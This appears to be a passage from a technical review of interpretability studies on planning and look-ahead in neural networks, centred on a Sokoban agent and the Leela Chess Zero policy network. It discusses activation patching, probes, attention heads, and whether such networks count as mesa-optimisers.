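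The evidence that the network evaluates routes is the weakest part of the case that it plans. A dead end weakens a route and a connection to the target strengthens it, so the arrows depend on where a route leads. The definition of planning allows heuristics and partial models, so an imperfect evaluation can still qualify. But in the level with equal routes, a built-in preference for "down" decided the outcome, and the network settled the first push while it was still extending the routes, so that level shows competition between routes but little evaluation. The dead-end level is better evidence of evaluation because the outcome of one branch changes which branch the network uses.

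By this definition, the network searches when it looks for a path for a single box, because it tries alternatives, abandons those that fail and keeps one that connects. The case that it searches over whole solutions is much weaker. That would require comparing different orders of pushing the boxes or different assignments of boxes to targets. These comparisons matter most in hard levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues have not identified a mechanism for them. The clearest examples also come from specially built levels. To learn how much of the agent's play depends on search, researchers could count how often rival routes for one box coexist on ordinary levels and check whether changing the routes' strengths reverses the choice.

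### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found an agentic mesa-optimiser. They use "agentic" to distinguish it from an earlier claim that transformers are mesa-optimisers because they carry out a kind of linear regression on their input. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

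FAR AI, the research organisation behind this work, had already called the network a mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the agent's behaviour and plans that predates the evidence from the weights. Its researchers have also used related terms quite broadly. Another FAR AI post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a network that marks dead ends and works back from them until only the path remains. Because this procedure can connect any two points in the maze, the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", though one with too narrow a range of goals to be very useful for studying more capable systems.

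Hubinger and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network meets the first requirement at least for the routes of single boxes. It also represents where the targets are and has kernels that connect boxes to them, so one could call "boxes on targets" its objective. But that objective may exist only in how the kernels work, just as a route-finding program can reach a destination without containing a function that scores the value of arriving. The arrow strengths are the best candidate for such a score, but they measure how well a route is connected more than how desirable its result is.

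Taufeeque and colleagues note that the arrows leave out the cost of each step, and they treat this as a harmless difference between the network's value function and its training reward. But a planner with exactly the right objective could also choose the longer route if, to save time, it accepted the first complete route it found. The network's choice of the longer route therefore does not show that it has a different goal.

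The gaps in the analysis matter more for the claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser than for the description of how routes grow. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan the network picks for no apparent reason. If unlabelled channels influence those choices, the known parts of the network do not account for everything it optimises for. The evidence supports a learned procedure that builds and selects routes, but it supports calling the network a mesa-optimiser only if that procedure's built-in aim counts as an explicit objective.

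The researchers hope that similar methods could find and correct the goals of language-model agents that search internally. In Sokoban, they already knew the goal and used it to interpret the channels, so they have not yet tested whether the method can uncover an unknown goal.

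## Look-ahead in a chess policy network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) can play without search, but it learned to match the results of a Monte Carlo tree search. Its training was therefore not purely model-free reinforcement learning, unlike that of the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward alone.

### A network that imitates a search

Leela's training games come from self-play with the search switched on. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how it works. For every legal move *a* in a position, the search stores the probability P(a) that the policy network gives the move, the number of visits N(a) it has made to that move, and the average value Q(a) of the positions it found there, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It then visits the move with the highest score

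Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ_b N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

where the sum is the total number of visits so far and c is a number that grows slowly with them. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy network likes but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, a quiet move and a sacrifice, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. The search visits the quiet move 99 times, with an average value of 0.2, then tries the sacrifice once and finds a value of 0.9. With c = 2, the quiet move now scores 0.39 and the sacrifice 1.4. If the values stay the same, the sacrifice gets all of the next 500 visits, for a total of 501 out of 600. Training moves the policy network's probabilities towards these shares of the visits, so the sacrifice's probability rises from 5 per cent towards 84 per cent.

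*Chessformer* (2026), a paper on a later Leela network, describes this cycle as distilling the play of strong search-enabled players back into the model. Most interpretability research uses the version called T82. Its developers trained it on the search results of an earlier model, not on games it generated itself, according to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

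Planning in Sokoban is evidence that reward alone can produce planning, but Leela's training target for a single position already summarises the values of many later positions. When a move scores best in the search because of something that happens two turns later, the network can match the search only by taking that later event into account or by using a heuristic that happens to give the same answer. Look-ahead in Leela would therefore show that gradient descent can train a network to do some of a search's work in one forward pass, but not that reward alone would have produced look-ahead.

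The training target gives a probability for each immediate move but omits the lines that the search examined. It does not require the network to represent the opponent's reply or its own next move. However, the positions that arise after those moves are often training examples too, so the network learns to find the later move when given those positions and could use the same mechanisms to anticipate it.

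Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a later Leela network further by self-play without search, rewarding it only for the results of its games. After about two thousand steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and it played about as well as before or slightly better. This training is closer to model-free reinforcement learning, but it started from a network that Miłosz and colleagues describe as a distilled approximation of search, so it leaves open whether reward alone could have produced look-ahead.

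### Strong play from an unknown mechanism

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network would need something like a tree search to judge chess moves well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that could have been used to test this guess. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 analyse every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To choose a move, the program uses the network to rate each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest rating.

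Ruoss and colleagues compared their largest network with other engines in a tournament and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole solution.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
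| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues call the higher rating grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because nobody has tested them at slower, classical time controls.

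Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers. Ruoss and colleagues take its success as a sign that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation into a transformer. As in Sokoban, though, a large enough set of heuristics might give similar answers.

They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because a deeper network could carry out more steps of an iterative computation. On a smaller set of puzzles, the network with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent, the one with 4 solved 40.5, the one with 8 solved 79.5, the one with 16 solved 81.3 and the one with 32 solved 79.5. The jump between four and eight layers is consistent with an unrolled search, but extra layers also allow more complex heuristics. Neither explanation predicts that four layers would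 do worse than two.

The agent's mistakes also leave open whether it looks ahead. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switches between ways of winning and never finishes the game. The training data rated every forced checkmate at 100 per cent, whether it takes three moves or five, and the agent has no memory of what it was trying to do on the previous turn. It therefore doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next, but it could still look ahead anew on each turn. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may, because its design and strength are similar to those of the Leela network, where they found look-ahead by examining the activations.

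### One token for every square

T82 is a 15-layer transformer. (Ruoss and colleagues, who wrote before its design was public, describe it as convolutional.) A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words. In Leela, the tokens are the 64 squares of the board, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers.

Information moves between squares through attention heads, and each layer has 24 of them. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information the first square draws from the second, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, or attention entries. Jenner and colleagues put the network's size at 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues put it at about 95 million.

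For each square, the input specifies which piece is on it and which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the geometry of chess, just as the Sokoban network didn't have to learn that its environment is a grid.

At the output, the network computes two vectors for each square, one for its role as the start of a move (s) and one for its role as the destination (t). The score of a move from square *a* to square *b* is

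score(a → b) = s_a · t_b

and a softmax turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. The score of a move thus depends only on what the network has stored at the move's own two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the same would hold for future moves, so that information about a later move would sit on the squares it involves.

The network carries no memory from one turn to the next, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. T82 normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play equally well without them, so that they could edit a position without inventing a history for it.

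### A knight sacrifice and 22,500 other puzzles

One of their puzzles shows what look-ahead would have to achieve. White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn can capture it. The capture is Black's only reply, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Knight to g6 is the only winning move, but without a follow-up it would lose the knight. The rook move is the third move in the principal variation, counting each player's turn as one move.

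Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those where look-ahead seemed most likely. To remove puzzles with an easy answer, they excluded any where a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. Leela had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50 per cent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the third move didn't depend on an uncertain response. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

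Activation patching also required a corrupted version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an added pawn or a piece on a different square. From a few hundred candidates per puzzle, the researchers kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the correct move to less than 10 per cent but barely affected the weak network's. Such a change matters for a reason that the weak network doesn't detect. In the knight puzzle, the change is at h6. A piece there would block a rook on h4 from reaching the top of the board, which is probably why the change spoils the checkmate.

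### Patching the rook's future square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time, using activations from the corrupted position. They then measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, the knight's destination. This is the order one would expect if the change at h6 first affected what the network computes about the rook move, which then affected its choice of the knight move.

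The pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among squares other than the first target, the third target and the corrupted square averages 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37. However, an effect of 1.88 would lower a probability of 90 per cent only to 58, and the network would still play the correct move.

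Patching the opponent's squares had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that losing track of the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Both explanations are plausible, but a line of play includes both players' moves, and this test provides causal evidence only for White's moves.

### Heads that connect the moves

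To find out how information about the rook's move gets from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. The twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than the others. In the knight puzzle, the relevant entry in this head is the one through which g6 receives information from h4. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

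They then set this single entry to zero and left the network's other roughly 1.5 million attention entries unchanged. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route by which later moves affect the first.

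Other heads seem to compute what a later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues used attention patterns to identify 22 heads in which squares draw information from squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could show what a rook on h4 would attack, although no rook is there yet.

To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles that continue after the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle because it ends in checkmate. In 60 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random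 square had little effect.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. The probe knows the first move's target square, t₁, and gives every square y the probability

Pr(y) = softmax_y( (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c )

where h_y is the network's vector for square y, and U, V and c are learned from 70 per cent of the puzzles. Each matrix reduces 768 numbers to 32, so the probe scores how well two squares match, much as L12H12 does when it computes an attention entry. On the remaining puzzles, it found the right square 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, managed 15 per cent.

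The two matrices contain about 49,000 weights, far more than the 160 in Bush and colleagues' one-square Sokoban probe, so this probe could compute more of the answer itself. The result on the random network shows that it can't compute most of the answer from a scrambled version of the board. A stricter comparison would use a trained network that plays too weakly to solve the puzzles, because that network would still contain useful features, such as attacked squares.

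Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on T82 without the fine-tuning, mainly to study puzzles where the network drops a correct solution. Their probe reached 90 per cent on the puzzles the network solves, so the fine-tuning probably did not create the representation of future moves.

### Look-ahead or a tactical pattern?

A strong human player might find knight to g6 without calculating, because a sacrifice that draws a pawn away from the king is a familiar idea. A network could learn this idea as a heuristic that detects a pawn shielding a king, a knight that can force the pawn to leave, and a square from which a rook could attack along the opened line. Such a heuristic could store information on h4 and pass it to g6, so the patching results and L12H12 do not rule it out.

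The experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain this way, because its result depends on what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached, and only the heads for the right type of piece matter. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably also have simpler uses. The probe is also somewhat against a collection of unrelated patterns, since one set of weights identifies the third move across thousands of puzzles. Together, the results make look-ahead the more likely explanation, but no one has yet traced the computation step by step, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for many parts of the Sokoban network's planning.

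The causal evidence is also less specific than the best evidence from Sokoban. When Bush and colleagues inserted a later step into the corridor mouth, their agent made a different first push that fitted the new plan. In the chess network, patching h4 damages information about the rook move and makes the knight move less likely. To match the Sokoban experiment more closely, researchers could insert a different third move and check whether the network chooses the first move that prepares for it.

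The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusions. Jenner and colleagues reasonably used only puzzles that Leela solves, since a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the correct line at all. Their percentages therefore describe positions selected for difficulty and for Leela's success. They do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, and the paper does not claim that it always does. The difficulty filter also removed only puzzles that a tiny network can solve. Leela has almost 300 times as many parameters, so it could have many heuristics that the tiny network lacks.

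Sacrifices make up an unusually large share of what remained. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17 per cent of the selected puzzles separately and found weaker effects throughout. For L12H12 the result reversed, with the 4,095 other entries together mattering more than the one between the two target squares. The claim about this head therefore applies mainly to sacrifices.

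### Later moves and different positions

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. The first move's target square is numbered 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is type 112, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

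The effects depend strongly on the type of position. Among three-move puzzles, patching L12H12 has the largest effect in type 112. In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In some longer lines without checkmate, a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more.

Cruz also tested longer solutions, including 2,200 puzzles of seven moves. Patching the target square of the fifth move has a strong effect in type 11223, where the opponent's replies land on the same squares as the solver's first two moves, but hardly any effect in type 11233. Patching has only small effects for the seventh move, and a probe identifies that move's target square only slightly more often than in a random network.

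Cruz describes this as processing information up to seven moves ahead. Because every second move belongs to the opponent, the seventh move is the solver's fourth, counting the one about to be played. The evidence is good for the solver's second move, varies with the type of position for the third and is weak for the fourth. Probes can also decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves has no clear effect, so the evidence for the opponent's half of the line is only correlational.

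In these results, a later move by the solver tends to matter most when the two moves before it land on the same square and it lands elsewhere. It matters less when all three moves land on different squares, and least when it lands on the same square as the opponent's move just before it. This order holds for the third and fifth moves but only roughly for the seventh. L12H12 mostly follows it too, carrying information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square in some positions, and weakly from the seventh move's square in a few. There are exceptions, such as type 12334.

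Cruz takes this as a sign that the network learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance into the future. This is reasonable, but a heuristic that matches the pattern "sacrifice here, follow up there" would show the same regularity. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Two lines at once

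Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results could support look-ahead but not search. Cruz looked for positions where the network's policy is split between two lines, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30 per cent, and then give the next two moves in that line at least 70 per cent. One line had to be the correct solution, neither could be a quick checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

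When Cruz patched the target square of line B's third move, the network often became more likely to play line A's first move, and patching line A's third move often made line B's first move more likely. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between the lines. The network therefore seems to look ahead along both lines in at least some positions. The published curves are based on small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

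This result does not yet show that the network compares the lines internally. The final softmax makes the probabilities of all moves add up to 100 per cent, so lowering only one move's score raises the probability of every other move. Suppose the two first moves have 45 per cent each and all other moves share 10 per cent. If patching lowers the score of B's first move by 1 and changes no other score, the probability of A's first move rises to 63 per cent. The network could therefore process the two lines separately and compare them only in the final softmax.

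Whether that counts as search depends on how much evaluation search requires. The network represents parts of two plans, and each plan's third move supports its first, so the choice between them depends on later moves. But the experiments do not identify anything that measures how good the end of a line is, or anything like the competition Taufeeque and colleagues found between box routes in Sokoban. They give fairly strong evidence of look-ahead but only suggestive evidence of search, so they partly support Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess.

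Cruz also built some positions by hand in which two first moves each lead to checkmate on the third move, which did not occur in the Lichess puzzles. In these positions, L12H12 did connect the third move of one line with the first move of the other. In one of them, the head attends mainly, but weakly, to the squares of the two checkmates, and the network plays neither.

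## When the chess network looks ahead and still plays the wrong move

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. Without search, Leela's T82 network fails to solve more than a tenth of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In the puzzles it fails, the network may never represent the winning line, or it may represent the line but give more weight to something else.

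To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which moves the network favours partway through its computation. Sandmann and colleagues read a move distribution from every layer of T82. In the 2026 version of their paper, they claim that in some positions look-ahead computes the correct solution, but a preference for safe play then overrides it.

### Reading a move from every layer

Their method, the logit lens, applies a network's output stage to the activations of an intermediate layer. Each layer of T82 has an attention part and then a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Each part updates a square's vector h by

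h′ = LayerNorm(αh + f(h))

where f is the part's own computation, α is a constant of about 2.34, and LayerNorm brings the vector to a standard size and then rescales each of its numbers by a learned amount. To read layer k, the researchers set f to zero in all later layers, keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the policy output. They also drop the constants that LayerNorm normally adds, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

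Each reading is the distribution the network would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Sandmann and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 14, so the reading at layer 14 is the normal output. In a tournament between the readings, the rating rises from 351 for the input to 1,117 for layer 11, then to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 for layers 12, 13 and 14. The last three layers account for more than half of the improvement.

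The ranking of the legal moves also changes late in the network. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of moves that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In Leela, the typical value is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, so an early layer's ranking is a poor predictor of the final one. In the GPT-2 language models, the value rises almost steadily.

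### A checkmate that disappears in two layers

In one puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check and force checkmate on the next move. The table shows the percentage probability that each reading assigns to this move and to four other queen moves.

| Black's move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
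| Queen takes h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3 | 1.1 | 15.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |

The winning move ranks first at every layer from 0 to 13, but the last layer ranks a quiet retreat to c8 first instead. Stockfish rates the position after that retreat as lost for Black by almost five pawns.

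T82 also has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At the puzzle position, it gives Black a 96.0 per cent chance of losing, but after the queen takes on f1, it gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning. The value output therefore reflects the win one move later, but neither of the network's outputs reflects it when Black has to choose.

### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

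Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters for difficulty and a predictable reply similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required T82 to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent in the position where that move was due. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They applied the same filters to puzzles that T82 gets right, which left 23,601 solved puzzles.

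They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect on the first move. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95 per cent of the effects from patching a random square. This was true of 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 suitable puzzles. The probe for the third move was up to 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

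The next test used L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Sandmann and colleagues tested the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the one relevant attention entry, the correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles. When they cut the head's other 4,095 entries together, it lost first place in 9.8 per cent. A head in the next layer, L13H3, partly backs up L12H12, and cutting the relevant entry in both heads raised the share from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent.

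These effects are clear but mostly modest. The correct move often leads only narrowly at layer 13, with a median probability of 39 per cent, so a small change can displace it. Cutting the entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1 in only 14.7 per cent of the puzzles. A drop of 1 would reduce a probability of 39 per cent to 19 per cent. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two showed a similar pattern on forgotten puzzles and two had no visible effect.

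### A late preference for safe play

In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves, and they measured this with terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation adds up readable features such as king safety. If c is one of these features, s the current position and s_m the position after move m, a layer's preference for the feature is

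Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. A layer that gives them 40 and 60 per cent has a preference of −10, and one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent has a preference of +15.

In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers put more weight on moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

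To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations at all 64 squares. The vector was a multiple of the direction that most increases the final preference for a feature. They chose the multiple using half of the general puzzles and measured the effect on the other half, over 200 random splits.

Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer, had the largest effect, raising the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. At the strength that worked best on the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7 per cent of the separate forgotten set, excluding 53 puzzles that appear in both sets. Using random vectors instead helped far less.

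### Why the training target is not to blame

T82 learned to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search had favoured the quiet moves, the network would have been matching it correctly. To check whether the search had done so, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search with its original settings on every forgotten puzzle.

On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The search succeeded because it tried the move and evaluated the resulting position, where the value output gave the solver an average winning chance of 75.6 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent at the puzzle position.

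In 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3 per cent of solved ones, the reading at layer 13 is closer to this training target than the output is. The last layer therefore usually moves the network away from its target on forgotten puzzles and towards it on solved ones.

The researchers searched with T82 itself, but its training data came from an earlier model, whose search might have missed more of the solutions. Even so, a target that favours the right move so heavily is unlikely to have caused the network to choose the wrong one. The loss would have penalised the error if the puzzle positions had occurred in training, but they probably never did, so a preference that worked well on the training games could carry over to them uncorrected.

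The full engine mostly corrects the error. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move, using the policy from either the output or layer 13. A node is one position in the search, and with a single node the engine plays the policy's top move.

| Puzzles and source of the policy | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
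| Forgotten, output | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 99.1 |
| Forgotten, layer 13 | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 99.3 |
| Solved, output | 100.0 | 99.98 | >99.99 | >99.99 | 99.99 or more |
| Solved, layer 13 | 76.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

Removing the last layer would make the network solve fewer puzzles overall. It would get about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles right but fail about 5,500 that it now solves.

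### Whether the early favourite is a solution

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct move ranks first at just one intermediate layer, and a move can rank first for the wrong reason. In the checkmate puzzle, queen takes f1 already ranks first after layer 0, when the reading gives 98 per cent of the probability to four captures by the queen. A crude preference for captures would produce this ranking, and the best capture happens to win. The move's rise from 60 to 88 per cent at layer 12 is better evidence of look-ahead, because L12H12 acts at that layer.

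Nearly all the forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so many of the cases where the solution led in an early layer could be coincidences. In the first version of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues reported that new solutions appear most often at the beginning and end of the network, but the moves read from the layers at the beginning are very weak chess.

The lens can also mix up the present move with a later one. In a puzzle that T82 solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then checkmates by moving a rook to h6. At layer 12, the lens gives the rook move 52 per cent and the knight move 28 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move is attractive because it puts pressure on the white king. But the policy output scores a move from the vectors at its start and destination squares, where information about later moves also seems to be stored.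 The lens may therefore be reading the planned checkmate as a candidate for the current turn.

The cutting experiments avoid much of this problem because they test whether information about the third move supports the first. But they cover only the 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move is still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the entries in both heads removes it from first place in 32.2 per cent of those, or about 1,200 puzzles, compared with 8.4 per cent for comparable cuts elsewhere in the two heads. The experiments therefore demonstrate a dependence on look-ahead in only a minority of the forgotten puzzles, though these figures are lower bounds because the information can take other routes.

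### Whether steering found the cause

The steering results fit the safety explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one. Forcing moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so any change that made the network play more boldly should help it solve more puzzles.

The gains on the general set give some support to this alternative. Steering solved 62.4 per cent of the set's forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. With 519 gains in total, these rates imply that roughly 280 were forgotten puzzles and 240 were not, so almost half of the gains came from positions where the lens had shown no correct answer to override.

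Sandmann and colleagues examined whether their features merely stand for types of move, such as captures and checks. Features that separate these types better tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But threats by either side and the exposure of the opponent's king helped more than this relationship predicts. The safety of the network's own king, an equally natural measure of caution, barely exceeded the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

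They also steered the network at layer 2, well before the final layer, and reached 92.1 per cent. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement in the correct move's log odds still appeared in the final layer. This supports their view that steering weakens something that happens in that layer. It does not identify the component responsible, and they acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how the network implements a safety preference.

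Alternatively, look-ahead may give a less certain answer in forgotten puzzles. The lower probe accuracy would fit this, although the random-weight probes suggest that uncertain look-ahead is not the only reason for it. Most sacrifices in real games fail, so a network with weak evidence for a sacrifice should often play something else. The "override" would then be a reasonable response to uncertain evidence that goes wrong on puzzles, where sacrifices work far more often than usual. To test which explanation is right, researchers could compare forgotten and solved puzzles in which the look-ahead signal is equally strong. If a preference for safe play is the cause, the forgotten puzzles should differ mainly in how risky the winning move appears.

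### A mechanism can affect the output without deciding it

All the causal experiments were done on T82. Sandmann and colleagues found the gap between "solved at some layer" and "solved in the output" in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but lucky early guesses could again account for some of it. All the networks apply normalisation after each update, which makes the lens harder to use than in most language models. The result is best read as proof that the effect exists in one network.

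Even in the checkmate puzzle, look-ahead affects the output, though other influences outweigh it. Cutting one entry in L12H12 lowers the final probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The conclusion that look-ahead finds the solution and the network "does not use it" therefore goes slightly too far.

This narrower conclusion holds whether the competing influence is caution, uncertainty or something else, and it limits what the earlier chess results can predict. By the patching test, look-ahead was present in about 4,800 forgotten puzzles, yet the network played the wrong move in every one. Anyone who expected the mechanism found in solved puzzles to determine Leela's play would have been wrong each time. To predict the network's moves, researchers would also need to measure how often look-ahead outweighs competing influences in ordinary positions, which neither set of selected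 puzzles can show.

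## Which networks learn to plan, and how far the planner can be reused

Almost all the causal evidence about chess comes from one network, and most of the Sokoban evidence comes from DRC(3,3). Smaller experiments on other networks give some idea of what a learned planner needs. Bush and colleagues examined two more DRCs, a ResNet without memory, and a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) examined DRC(1,1) and a different ResNet.

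| Network and game | Training steps | Can a probe read future moves? | Does the plan improve with computation? | Do edits redirect the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | 250 million; 2 billion | Yes, in every layer | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1), Sokoban | 2 billion | Yes, but less far ahead | Yes | Not reported |
| DRC(1,9), Sokoban | 100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, less reliably for boxes |
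| DRC(9,1), Sokoban | 100 million | Yes, in late layers | Yes | Yes, with vectors four times as long |
| ResNet with 24 blocks, Sokoban | 250 million | Yes, best in middle layers | From layer to layer | Yes, with vectors four times as long |
| ResNet with 9 blocks, Sokoban | 2 billion | Yes | From layer to layer | Not reported |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | 250 million | Partly, for the next 16 steps | In a few examples | Not reported |

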